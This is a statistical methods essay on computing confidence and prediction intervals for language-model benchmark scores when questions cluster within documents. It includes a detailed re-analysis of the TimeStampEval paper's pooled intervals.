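The adjusted Wilson interval did about as well as the adjusted Agresti–Coull interval. Coverage of the plain cluster bootstrap never reached 95%, and stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With only three texts per person, the adjusted analytic intervals again had about 95% coverage, except for the plus-or-minus interval around the score, which fell short, as expected for a score so close to 100%.

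The hierarchical bootstrap's good result is partly a coincidence. With 20 people and 30 texts each, it counts the random variation between texts twice, which makes its standard deviation about 7% too large. This offsets the lack of a t correction, since the t multiplier for 20 people is about 7% larger than 1.96. With three texts per person the double counting is much greater, and Anglin found the method too cautious there. With hundreds of items per document the double counting would disappear, and the interval would be too narrow. Anglin recommends the hierarchical bootstrap for moderate numbers of texts, but it isn't reliable for long documents with many questions.

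Anglin's results contradict Bowyer and colleagues' remark that "to our knowledge there are no readily available frequentist methods" tailored to clustered data. Korn and Graubard published one in 1998, and SAS offers it along with several related methods. In the free statistics language R, *svyciprop* computes intervals for proportions from surveys, and *clusterpci* computes a score interval (the Wilson type) from the number of correct answers and items in each cluster. Few people who test language models read survey statistics, where such methods are found.

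It is unclear whether these methods would have done well in Bowyer's simulation. Anglin's population corresponds to a d of 8, and Bowyer's prior for d produces a value that high about once in 3,000 data sets, so the two studies hardly overlap. Bowyer et al. didn't test the adjusted Wilson interval, and Anglin didn't test a Bayesian model. Anglin also used only one accuracy and one ρ, and names this as a limitation. Short (2019) studied clustered diagnostic tests in the dissertation *Confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for a single proportion*, found that coverage in small samples could still be improved, and proposed a further correction.

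Anglin's conditions are more realistic for most tests built from documents, because high accuracy and a ρ near 0.1 are common, while an average ρ of 0.6 is uncommon. This favours the adjusted Wilson interval as the default. The beta-binomial model is a good alternative for a tester who is willing to choose a prior for ρ based on earlier tests.

### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Miller and Bowyer's group appear to give opposite advice. Miller recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem and multiplying them by 1.96, and considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The title of Bowyer's paper says not to use the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

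Much of the disagreement is about which tests people run. Miller assumes "a large number of questions", and his three clustered examples have between 250 and 1,045 clusters. With 250 clusters the t multiplier is 1.97, so the methods in this section would barely change his intervals. Bowyer et al. accept that the central limit theorem works for tests with thousands of items. They chose their title partly to avoid suggesting that the theorem is always safe above some fixed number of items.

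Miller and Bowyer et al. disagree about medium-sized tests. Miller applies the same formula to HumanEval, which has 164 questions, and sets no minimum size. Bowyer et al. argue that it is hard to tell whether a given test is large enough, so it is better to use a method that works at any size and takes no more effort. This argument is convincing for a single model and independent items, because the Wilson interval takes one line of code. But the gain at these sizes is small. In Bowyer et al.'s simulation, the 1.96 interval had 92.5% coverage even at 100 items, close to the nominal 95%.

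When test items share documents, Miller's formula needs a large number of documents, however many items there are. DROP, with its 588 passages, is the kind of test he had in mind. A test with 2,000 items from ten transcripts is too small. Miller doesn't warn that the multiplier 1.96 is too low when there are few documents. With ten documents, following his guide exactly, and so leaving out the factor m/(m − 1), gives about 90% coverage if the document accuracies are normally distributed, and less if they are skewed.

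*Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* reports that the plus-or-minus interval often has markedly low coverage for small proportions, and that its lower limit can fall below zero. The American Community Survey, the largest sample survey of US households, still uses it.

Bowyer's group has a strong case against using 1.96 standard errors in small samples, and Arawjo's simulations support it. The case for Bayesian methods in particular is weaker. For small sets of independent right-or-wrong items, Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval, and advises strongly against bootstraps below 100 items. When two models answer the same items, however, an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer's Bayesian method and ran much faster. The Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 items.

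### Borrowing the correlation from other results

All these methods estimate the differences between documents from the test itself, and two or three documents are too few for that. Qiu instead took ρ from other data, such as a pilot or other systems' results on the same test, and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage on the concentrated tests rose to between 93% and 98% for GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% for SWE-bench. The SWE-bench tests included some with tasks from a single repository, where the cluster bootstrap had zero coverage.

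Results from three earlier systems were enough on SWE-bench. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with six source questions gave 90% coverage and one with 15 gave 93%. The method did badly when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage of 61% for the smaller pilot and 76% for the larger one in tests with ten templates. The reliability of a borrowed ρ also depends on how similar the two tests are, and Qiu warns against assuming that a ρ estimated for one model will suit another.

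### Which interval to use

The choice depends mainly on the number of documents. The score matters too, because skew grows as it approaches 0% or 100%.

| Documents | Score between about 30% and 70% | Score nearer to 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No interval for new documents without a borrowed ρ | The same |
| 2 to 4 | Each document's accuracy, and an interval with a borrowed ρ if one is available | The same |
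| 5 to 30 | t with m − 1 degrees of freedom, or adjusted Wilson | Adjusted Wilson |
| 31 to 300 | t with m − 1 degrees of freedom | Adjusted Wilson |
| More than 300 | 1.96 clustered standard errors | Adjusted Wilson if only a few documents contain errors (or, for a very low score, right answers) |

The boundaries between rows are approximate. Two to four documents get a separate row because the t multiplier is 12.7 for two, 4.3 for three and 3.2 for four, which usually makes the interval too wide to be useful. Anglin's simulations also start at five people. When documents differ greatly in size, the true degrees of freedom are fewer than m − 1, and the CR2 correction should come first.

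A perfect score needs separate treatment because the clustered standard error is zero and the formula for the effective sample size gives zero divided by zero. If the model had got all 200 items right, the Wilson lower limit would be 98.1% with the items treated as independent, 93.7% with a borrowed ρ of 0.131, and 72% with each document counted as a single observation. The tester can't tell from the scores which limit is right, so they should report the ρ they used and its source.

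## The sentence-set-pooled intervals of TimeStampEval

McCammon built TimeStampEval for an automated podcast that mixes AI narration with clips of speeches in Congress. A language model picks quotes from the official written record, and a second step finds each quote in the audio so that software can extract the clip. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript that gives each sentence's start and end times in milliseconds. The model under test gets a quote and the whole transcript, and must return the start time of the quote's first sentence and the end time of its last.

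An answer is right only if both times match exactly. A model that starts one sentence late gets no credit, because the podcast would play the quote without its opening. For some experiments McCammon also reports an adjusted accuracy that counts such off-by-one errors as correct, but the confidence intervals are for the strict score.

Most of the paper's experiments use a single transcript, from a House sitting on June 11, 2025. The intervals come from a separate test with ten transcripts.

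### The ten-transcript test

Rerunning every model and prompt would have cost too much, so McCammon tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prompt layout that had worked best. In this layout the quote comes before the transcript, and each sentence comes before its times. The model could reason before answering. The transcripts came from the sittings below, listed from longest to shortest. Lengths are in thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

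| Thousands of tokens | Sitting |
|---|---|
| 859 | Senate, March 31, 2025 |
| 516 | House, September 28, 2006 |
| 255 | House, July 3, 2025 |
| 212 | House, July 17, 2025 |
| 162 | House, April 16, 2021 |
| 123 | Senate, January 1, 2013 |
| 83 | Senate, October 15, 1990 |
| 78 | Senate, July 18, 1994 |
| 76 | Senate, February 7, 1989 |
| 44 | House, June 12, 2025 |

Each run drew nine passages at each of five lengths (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 sentences), spread evenly over the first, middle and last thirds of the transcript, for a total of 45. Four runs gave 180 passages per transcript and 1,800 in all, and the model had one attempt at each.

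McCammon used a separate random seed for every run on every transcript and describes the draws as independent, so each of the four runs had its own passages. If the runs had shared passages, the test would have had only 450 different ones, each counted four times. Some passages almost certainly still overlapped. At the paper's average of 44 tokens per sentence, the shortest transcript has about 1,000 sentences, and the four runs together drew 756 sentences from it.

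Every quote was copied exactly from the transcript, which makes the task easier than the podcast's. The official record and the speech transcript often differ in wording. When McCammon altered the quotes slightly to imitate this, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the House transcript of June 11 fell from 97.2% to 87.8%. McCammon did not test the altered quotes on the ten transcripts. McCammon notes that the intervals apply only to exact quotes, which ordinary text search finds more cheaply and reliably than a language model.

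### What "sentence-set-pooled" means

McCammon doesn't define the term, but elsewhere in the paper a "set" is one sampled passage. The prompt experiments, for example, use "12 sets per length", and the plan for the ten-transcript test lists one attempt per set. The published formula fits this reading. It averages the scores over all attempts at a passage, so a passage with one attempt scores 0 or 1. It then pools the 1,800 passage scores from all transcripts, runs and lengths, and treats them as independent items.

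The formula in the paper has separate indices for transcript, run, length and passage, but they serve only to add up the scores. Shuffling the passages among the transcripts would leave the interval unchanged.

Balancing the passages over lengths and thirds makes the score slightly more stable than the formula assumes. The accuracies below suggest that accounting for this would narrow the interval by only about 1%.

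| Group | Passages | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,800 | 52 | 97.1% | 96.3% to 97.9% |
| House | 900 | 39 | 95.7% | none |
| Senate | 900 | 13 | 98.6% | 97.8% to 99.3% |
| 1 sentence | 360 | 18 | 95.0% | 92.7% to 97.3% |
| 2 sentences | 360 | 8 | 97.8% | 96.3% to 99.3% |
| 3 sentences | 360 | 8 | 97.8% | 96.3% to 99.3% |
| 5 sentences | 360 | 10 | 97.2% | 95.5% to 98.9% |
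| 10 sentences | 360 | 8 | 97.8% | 96.3% to 99.3% |
| First third | 589 | 6 | 99.0% | 98.2% to 99.8% |
| Middle third | 612 | 28 | 95.4% | 93.8% to 97.1% |
| Last third | 599 | 18 | 97.0% | 95.6% to 98.4% |

McCammon reports percentages, from which the numbers of wrong answers can be calculated. They add up to 52 whether summed by chamber, length or third, so rounding has not distorted the counts. The thirds have unequal numbers of passages because the sampling program sometimes had to look outside a third for a suitable passage. The paper does not give an interval for the House, but the same formula would give 94.3% to 97.0%.

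The paper does not report scores for the ten individual transcripts, which are needed to compute a clustered interval. It also does not break scores down by year, although the abstract states that accuracy is stable across decades.

### The guidance that the paper cites

McCammon attributes the method to "Anthropic's statistical guidance" and cites "Anthropic, 2024c", which the reference list identifies as Anthropic's March 2024 announcement of its Claude 3 models. The announcement, reprinted in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), has no advice on confidence intervals or clustering. Its only connection with TimeStampEval is a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find a sentence hidden in a large amount of text. The announcement reports that Claude 3 Opus scored above 99% on this test but gives no interval.

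The citation is probably a mix-up. Three entries in the reference list link to the same announcement. None links to Miller's guide, which Anthropic published in November 2024 and which does contain statistical guidance.

If McCammon meant Miller's guide, the intervals follow part of it. The standard error comes from the central limit theorem, the multiplier is 1.96, repeated attempts would be averaged first, and the number of items appears next to each score. But Miller also tells testers to cluster standard errors when questions come in related groups, and McCammon didn't, although several quotes from one transcript are much like Miller's example of several questions about one reading passage. Miller also suggests reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. The TimeStampEval results tables show the 1,800 questions but not the ten transcripts, which are given in the description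 of the test.

Miller warns against a "pooled standard error", which is calculated by treating several answers to the same question as independent. McCammon avoids that error by using one attempt per passage, but makes a similar one by pooling several passages from the same transcript as if they were independent.

Following Miller's clustered formula exactly would have improved the interval greatly, but with only ten transcripts it would still have been somewhat too narrow, as the section on small numbers of documents explains.

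### Intervals for new transcripts

McCammon wants the intervals to show how the model would do on new transcripts from the same Record. Of the four possible targets, only this one requires clustering on documents.

According to McCammon, the pooled intervals already "include both within-day sampling variation (different passages) and across-day difficulty differences". This is half true. If some transcripts are harder than others, the 1,800 scores do vary more than they would within a single transcript, and this extra variance enters the formula. The trouble is what the formula divides it by:

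- pooled formula: (document variance + item variance) / 1,800
- needed for new transcripts: document variance / 10 + item variance / 1,800

There were only ten draws of a transcript, so the pooled formula gives the differences between transcripts 1/180 of the weight they should have.

The pooled intervals are narrower than the spread within a transcript, although McCammon says they are wider. At 97% accuracy, the margin is ±2.5 points for 180 passages from one transcript and ±0.8 points for the pooled passages.

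How much wider the interval should be depends on the intra-cluster correlation ρ. The next table uses an accuracy of 97%, the ten transcripts as clusters, and a t multiplier of 2.26 for nine degrees of freedom. The last column gives the adjusted Wilson interval, which is better suited to a score this close to 100%.

| ρ | Standard deviation of accuracy between transcripts | Effective sample size | Margin with t | Adjusted Wilson interval |
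|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,800 | ±0.9 points | 95.9% to 97.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 points | 645 | ±1.5 points | 95.1% to 98.2% |
| 0.05 | 3.8 points | 181 | ±2.9 points | 92.6% to 98.8% |
| 0.10 | 5.4 points | 95 | ±4.0 points | 90.1% to 99.1% |

A ρ of 0.01 nearly doubles the published margin because each document has 180 questions; with three per document, its effect would be negligible.

Testing more passages from each transcript would add very little precision to an estimate of accuracy on other transcripts. McCammon lists assumptions for extending the intervals to other transcripts, and one is that the tester averages over enough passages, with more passages making the result more stable. If ρ is 0.05, doubling the passages to 360 per transcript raises the effective sample size only from 181 to 190, and no number of passages per transcript could raise it above 200.

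### What ρ could be

Without scores for each transcript, nobody outside the project can compute ρ. The chamber totals still say something about it.

The model's accuracy almost certainly differs between transcripts, whether because of the chamber or for some other reason. Its 52 wrong answers split 39 to 13 between the House and the Senate. If it were equally accurate on all ten transcripts, each wrong answer would be equally likely to come from either chamber, and a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

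The totals also limit how wide or narrow the clustered interval can be. It is narrowest if the 39 House errors are spread as evenly as possible over the five House transcripts and the 13 Senate errors over the Senate transcripts, and widest if each chamber's errors all come from one transcript.

| How the errors might be spread | House | Senate | ρ | Margin with t | Adjusted Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
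| As evenly as possible | 8, 8, 8, 8, 7 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.003 | ±1.1 points | 95.8% to 98.0% |
| More in the longest transcripts | 23, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.04 | ±2.7 points | 93.1% to 98.8% |
| All in one transcript per chamber | 39, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 13, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 | ±5.0 points | 87.1% to 99.4% |

So even the most favourable split gives a margin about 40% wider than the published one, and the least favourable gives a margin more than six times as wide as published. The published interval would be 96.3% to 97.9% in all three cases.

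The middle row is invented, but a similar pattern is plausible given McCammon's data. In another experiment, he joined three transcripts, cut the result to different lengths and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. Accuracy on exact quotes stayed above 95% up to 400,000 tokens, then fell to about 87% at 500,000 and 84% at 900,000. Two of the ten transcripts are longer than 500,000 tokens. At 87% accuracy, the 2006 House transcript would have 23 wrong answers out of 180.

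Reasoning evidently helps on long transcripts, because at 84% the longest Senate transcript alone would have had about 29 errors, and the whole Senate had 13. That is why it has only nine in the middle row. Reasoning may also remove most of the effect of length, and the errors may be spread quite evenly. A margin of two or three points seems the most reasonable guess, but ten published numbers would be enough to calculate it.

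### The choice of dates and chambers

All the recomputed intervals treat the ten transcripts as a random sample from the Record, but McCammon chose them by hand to get a mixture of years and lengths. Three of the five House sittings fall within five weeks in the summer of 2025. One transcript contains a 25-hour speech by Senator Cory Booker, and another contains an eight-hour speech by Representative Hakeem Jeffries.

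Choosing sittings for variety is better than taking ten consecutive ones, but the sample contains too many long sittings. McCammon puts a typical sitting at about 120,000 tokens, and these ten average 241,000. If long transcripts are harder, 97.1% understates accuracy on ordinary sittings. In the invented middle row of the table, accuracy on the eight shorter transcripts is 98.6%. Accuracy would also vary more between transcripts than in a random sample, which would make the clustered interval too wide. Other selection choices could make the score too high, and no standard error can correct for how the sittings were selected.

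The sample has the same number of passages from each transcript, so the score estimates accuracy on an average sitting. A podcast producer who takes quotes evenly from everything said in Congress would need to weight transcripts by length. The two longest transcripts would then get 57% of the weight, and the score in the middle row would drop from 97.1% to 94.8%.

The two chambers need different treatment from the transcripts because the chambers are not chosen by chance. Congress has only a House and a Senate, and the test includes both. They are strata, groups that the tester samples separately. The standard error then needs only the differences between transcripts within each chamber, and the t multiplier has eight degrees of freedom instead of nine. This would barely change the result. In the middle row, the margin falls from 2.7 points to 2.6. With all the errors in two transcripts,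 it rises from 5.0 to 5.3, because losing a degree of freedom raises both the standard error and the multiplier.

Using strata requires deciding how much weight to give each chamber. The 97.1% estimate applies when half the quotes come from each. For a podcast that takes four fifths of its quotes from the House, the estimate would be 96.2%.

The Senate's lead over the House is hard to interpret. By the pooled formula, it is 2.9 points with a margin of 1.5, which looks convincing. But if the errors were spread as in the middle row, the lead's standard error, computed from transcripts, would be 2.3 points, and the lead could easily be due to the choice of five sittings for each chamber. The transcripts also differ in length, with a median of about 212,000 tokens for the House and 83,000 for the Senate, and in date. Three of the Senate sittings are from before 1995, while the earliest House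 sitting is from 2006.

### The case for pooling

The pooled interval is right for someone who only wants to find more quotes in these ten transcripts. For that purpose, 1,800 passages are enough to measure the average to within about 0.8 points.

It could even be nearly right for new transcripts. If sittings within each chamber are equally hard, the errors are split unevenly only because the chambers differ, and the correct margin for an equal mix of House and Senate transcripts would be 0.9 points. Equal difficulty within each chamber seems unlikely because the House transcripts range from 44,000 to 516,000 tokens, but the published figures don't rule it out.

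The score is also impressive without any interval. The model found 1,748 of the 1,800 passages, even though the sittings span 36 years and the longest transcript is almost 20 times as long as the shortest. It made only 13 errors on the Senate transcripts, so it must have scored at least 92.8% on each of them, including the 25-hour speech. It made 39 errors on the House transcripts, so its accuracy on one of them could be as low as 78.3% if all the errors came from that transcript.

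Pooling works better for comparisons within transcripts. Every transcript contributes passages from its first, middle and last third, so a transcript that is hard throughout lowers all three scores, and much of the chance variation from the choice of transcripts cancels out when the scores are compared. The model scored 3.6 points higher on the first third than on the middle third, with a margin of 1.8 points by the pooled formula. Clustering could still matter, because one sitting with an unusually difficult middle might account for most of the 28 errors in the middle third, which the formula doesn't take into account. The order was different on the separate House transcript from June 11, where the same model with the same layout scored 95.0% on the first third and 98.3% on each of the others.

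The result for short quotes has better support. Single sentences scored 95.0% in the ten-transcript test, compared with 97.6% for all longer passages. McCammon regards the differences between lengths as small and unsystematic, and this 2.6-point difference is only just significant on its own, since the pooled margin is 2.4 points. But single sentences were also the hardest length for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the June 11 transcript, at 91.7%, and McCammon suggests a plausible reason, that a single sentence is easier to confuse with similar ones.

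The ten transcripts would be most useful for comparing two prompts or two models on the same 1,800 passages. Suppose two prompts gave different results on 60 passages, and the first was right on 40 of them. Its lead would be 1.1 points, and pairing the scores by passage would give a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The tester would still have to cluster the differences by transcript, as Miller recommends, to check that the lead didn't come from just one or two transcripts.

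McCammon ran only one prompt and one model on the ten transcripts, so the paper's comparisons come from the June 11 transcript. They use the same 60 passages for every prompt, with three attempts at each. The tables list 180 trials, but anyone adding intervals should average the three attempts at each passage and use a sample size of 60. This hardly matters for the largest differences. With reasoning switched off, the best layout scored 91.1% and the worst 38.9%, a gap of 52 points. A transcript from another sitting is very unlikely to reverse that order, although the size of the gap could well differ. In four tests with different amounts of reasoning, the best layout scored between 93.9% and 96.1%, and 60 passages are too few to rank those results.

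## From the interval to a forecast for new documents

The t interval for the invented data set, 70% to 94%, is a range for the model's mean accuracy over all the documents in the source. A lawyer with one new lease instead wants to know how the model will do on that lease, which is much harder to estimate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe an AI agent that faces two tasks. The agent has a 20% success rate on the task that comes up three quarters of the time and an 80% success rate on the other. Its mean success rate is 35%, which isn't its rate on either task.

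Two tests can also have the same mean score but different spreads. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about the validity of arguments. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both, but performance varied more from question to question on the questions about tables.

### The prediction interval

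A prediction interval is a range for the accuracy on one new document. With ā for the mean of the m document accuracies and s for their standard deviation, the textbook formula is

ā ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

where t has m − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root accounts for the new document's own distance from the true mean, and the 1/m accounts for the error in estimating that mean. In the invented data set s is 16.2 points, so the margin is 2.262 × 16.2 × 1.049, or about 38 points. The interval runs from 44% to 120%.

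Without the 1 under the root, the formula gives the confidence interval for the mean. If s stayed at 16.2 points, more documents would affect the two margins very differently:

| Documents | Margin for the mean | Margin for the next document |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±11.6 points | ±38.4 points |
| 40 | ±5.2 points | ±33.2 points |
| 100 | ±3.2 points | ±32.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.0 points | ±31.8 points |

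With enough documents, we can estimate the model's mean accuracy almost exactly, but its accuracy on the next document can still differ from that mean because accuracy varies between documents. By testing more documents we can estimate this variation better, but we can't reduce it.

Asking more questions per document narrows the forecast a little. The variance of the ten scores is 0.0262, of which 0.0197 comes from real differences between documents and 0.0065 from chance variation in the 20 questions per document. Because the interval above includes both sources, it is a forecast of the score on 20 questions about a new document. A forecast of the model's true accuracy on that document would use a standard deviation of √0.0197, or 14 points.

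### A forecast that stays below 100%

An upper limit of 120% is impossible, and the lower limit is suspect too, because the formula assumes that accuracies spread equally far above and below the mean. A beta distribution, which only takes values between 0 and 1 and can be lopsided, suits accuracies better. Matching its mean and variance to the data takes three steps:

1. Take the mean, 0.82, and the variance between documents, 0.0197.
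2. Divide 0.82 × 0.18 by 0.0197 and subtract 1. The result, 6.5, is the sum of the distribution's two parameters.
3. Split the sum in proportion to the mean. The parameters are 0.82 × 6.5 = 5.3 and 0.18 × 6.5 = 1.2.

The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 47% to 99%. Its median, 85%, is higher than its mean, so the model does better than the mean on most documents. The model's accuracy is below 60% on about one document in twelve. On 20 questions about a new document, the model would get at least 10 right about 96% of the time and all 20 right about 16% of the time.

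These figures leave out the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, which are only rough estimates from ten documents. The earlier 95% interval for the intra-cluster correlation ρ ran from 0.04 to 0.39. The range for a new document would be 65% to 94% if ρ were 0.04, and 16% to nearly 100% if it were 0.39.

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they combine several trials to predict a treatment's effect in a new setting. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) found that the usual interval can fall far short of its nominal coverage in realistic cases. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, report that intervals that ignore uncertainty in the between-study variance typically miss their nominal coverage. Their own intervals account for this uncertainty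 and typically reached 95% coverage with more than three studies. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, account for it by simulation. They repeatedly draw a plausible between-study variance, then a plausible mean given that variance, then a future effect.

The same approach works for documents if the tester adds one step to the Bayesian calculation of Bowyer and colleagues. For each retained pair of overall accuracy and spread, the tester draws one document accuracy from the corresponding beta distribution. The prediction interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these draws. The prior that Bowyer and colleagues use for the spread would make this interval very wide here, for the reason given in the section on small numbers of documents.

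Simulation doesn't help if the beta distribution is the wrong shape for the data. In the source where one transcript in ten is garbled, accuracy is 45% on garbled transcripts and 85% on the rest. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance would have a 95% range of about 53% to 98%, which leaves out every garbled transcript. That distribution would put fewer than 1% of transcripts at 45% accuracy or below, when the true share is 10%.

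A cruder forecast doesn't assume any shape for the distribution of document scores. If the next document comes from the same pool as the ten tested ones, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the new one scores below all the others is at most 1 in 11. In the invented data set, the lowest score is 50%, so the model would score at least 50% on 20 questions from a new document with a probability of at least 91%. Testing 19 documents would raise that probability to 95%. A forecast that the new score will fall between the lowest and highest tested scores requires 39 documents to reach 95%.

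### What "the same pool" means

All these calculations assume that the documents are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new one with any tested one would not change the probabilities. Drawing all the documents, including the new one, at random from a fixed list guarantees this. *Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey of prediction methods that make few assumptions about the data, describes a version for grouped data called hierarchical exchangeability, which requires the groups to be exchangeable with one another and the observations to be exchangeable within each group. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) proves a coverage guarantee for an observation from a new group under this condition. The guarantee is an average over new groups, so it can hold even if the method does badly on one kind of document.

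Exchangeability is most obviously in doubt when someone picked the documents by hand, as McCammon did with the TimeStampEval transcripts. Milletarì and Kundu, who also assume that tasks are drawn independently from a population, note that running the test more often can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The source may also change after the test. If the share of garbled transcripts rose from one in ten to three in ten, the model's mean accuracy would fall from 81% to 73%, even if its accuracy on each kind of transcript had not changed.

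When the mix of documents changes in a known way, the tester can reweight the test results to match. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates reliability separately for each domain of use and combines the estimates with weights for how often users will need each domain, and these weights can be uncertain too. The same method works for short and long documents, provided that the test included enough of both, since a test on short contracts alone gives no data on accuracy for 300-page ones.

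Changes in difficulty can be easy to overlook when new material looks like the old. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, where new versions of a maths problem may differ from the original in their numbers as well as their wording. Its statistical model includes each question's numerical load as a separate factor, to test whether new versions are still harder after accounting for the numbers. A model of accuracy on documents could include document length or transcript quality in the same way.

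### Documents the model has already read

A model may do better on documents in its training data than on documents written later. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference using two kinds of questions about scientific papers. Models had to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts and answer multi-step problems that a language model wrote based on the papers' theorems.

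Accuracy on the fill-in questions mostly fell for papers published after a model's training cutoff. It dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one set of abstracts, and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on another. On the multi-step problems, eight models did better on later papers, by 2.2 points on average. So a score on old documents may overestimate accuracy on new ones when remembering the text helps a model answer, and much less so otherwise.

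The 95% interval for the 2.2 points, 0.6 to 3.8, is probably too narrow for a claim about later papers in general. Zhang and colleagues computed it from 16 differences, one in mathematics and one in physics for each of eight models, and treated them as independent. But within each field, the models answered questions from largely the same papers. If the later papers happened to yield easier problems, all eight models' scores would have risen together.

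Sorting a test's documents into those the model was trained on and those it wasn't would be useful, but the scores meant to detect this are unreliable when the documents come from different periods. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tried these scores on 429 statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The scores mostly separated documents by period and type. One model had a searchable training corpus, so the researchers could check which documents were in it. Among documents of the same type and year, the score they checked did not separate those in the corpus from those missing from it.

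They recommend comparing a model with others that can't have seen the answers, because those models may not score at chance. Given only a date and asked whether US economic growth was strong in that quarter, such models scored up to 0.64 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, probably because they had learned broad differences between periods. Six of seven modern models did better than the main comparison model, which suggests that they had memorized outcomes.

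### Have intervals held on new documents?

A direct test would compute an interval on one set of documents, draw another set from the same source, and check whether the new score was consistent with the interval. The closest example is *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), in which Miller, Krauth and colleagues (not the Miller who wrote Anthropic's guide) rebuilt the SQuAD reading test with new articles. They drew 48 articles at random from the list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles that the original test had used, had crowdworkers write 7,938 questions in nearly the same way as for the original, and ran more than 100 existing models on the new questions.

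The new scores differed from the old ones by 1.5 points on average, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The ordinary 95% intervals for the new scores were ±0.6 points. If the old scores were equally precise, chance in which questions were sampled would by itself produce a typical difference of about 0.35 points.

The articles could account for the rest. With about 165 questions per article, a ρ of 0.07 would be enough to make a difference of 1.5 points ordinary. Small changes in how the crowdworkers worked may also have contributed. Because every model answered questions about the same 48 articles, the 100 models amount to little more than one trial of the intervals. Still, 95% of the models stayed within 2.7 points, which is a fairly good result for anyone who wants to apply a score to new documents from the same source.

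Changing the source had much larger effects. Model scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while human scores fell by 3.0 points at most. The Reddit and Amazon sets each had more than 1,900 documents, so an unlucky draw of documents is not a plausible explanation for those two drops.

### Checks on the documents at hand

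A tester can check the forecasting method by leaving out each document in turn, computing the prediction interval from the others, and seeing whether the omitted document's score falls inside it. In the invented data set, the score falls inside for nine of the ten documents. The exception is document 10, on which the model scored 50%. The other nine have a mean of 85.6% and give an interval that starts at about 56%. A beta distribution fitted to those nine puts the chance of a score as low as 50% at about 1 in 60.

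One miss in ten is common even when the intervals have the right coverage, so it doesn't prove that the method failed. It does show how much the forecast depends on having a hard document in the sample. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies the same kind of check to whole benchmarks instead of documents. It predicts models' missing scores from their other results and builds the prediction intervals for each benchmark by leaving that benchmark out.

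Leaving out random documents can't reveal a change over time, because documents from the same period remain in the sample. To look for such a change, the tester should hold out the latest documents and forecast their mean from the earlier ones. The margin for the difference between the two means is t × s × √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂), with m₁ earlier documents and m₂ later ones. With 30 earlier documents, 10 later ones and the spread of the invented data set, the margin is about 12 points, so a smaller change would easily go unnoticed. Splitting only ten documents into seven and three would give a margin of 26 points.

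A useful first step is to plot each document's accuracy against its date and its length. The plot often shows a downward slope or a separate cluster of low scores long before a formal test can confirm it. Some scatter is expected, since with 20 questions and a true accuracy of 82%, chance alone gives a document's score a standard deviation of 8.6 points. It also helps to read the low-scoring documents. If documents 9 and 10 are badly scanned, the tester can check how common bad scans are in the source, and that frequency is a better basis for a forecast than any curve fitted to ten points.

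### Estimating the accuracy on one particular document

Sometimes a user already has a few results on the document of interest. The document's own score may rest on too few questions, while the overall mean ignores what is special about it. Partial pooling combines the two. In its simplest form, the estimate is

w × (document's own accuracy) + (1 − w) × (overall mean)

w = (variance between documents) / (variance between documents + luck variance of the document's score)

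With 20 questions per document, w is 0.0197 / (0.0197 + 0.0065), or 0.75. The estimate for document 10 rises from 50% to 58%, and the estimate for document 1 falls from 100% to about 96%. If a document had only three questions, w would be 0.31, and a perfect score would give an estimate of 88%.

The fitted beta distribution gives nearly the same estimates by simple counting. The tester adds 5.3 right answers and 1.2 wrong ones to the document's results and recomputes the accuracy. Before the model is tested on the lawyer's new lease, its estimated accuracy there is 82%, with a range of 47% to 99%. If it gets five test questions about the lease right, the estimate rises to 90%, and the range narrows to 68% to nearly 100%.

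Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, applied this idea to language models' accuracy on individual topics. Instead of using the overall mean, they predicted each topic's accuracy with a regression on features such as the text of the questions and the model's confidence. They repeatedly drew small samples from large multiple-choice benchmarks and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. The squared error was on average 30% lower than with separate topic averages, and the confidence intervals were 20% narrower. Coverage was mostly above 90%, though in some cases a little below the nominal 95%.

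The gain from partial pooling shrinks as the data grow. It cut the squared error by 19% with 10 questions on every topic and by 14% with 50. On one set of text-generation tasks, where separate averages were already precise, it increased the error.

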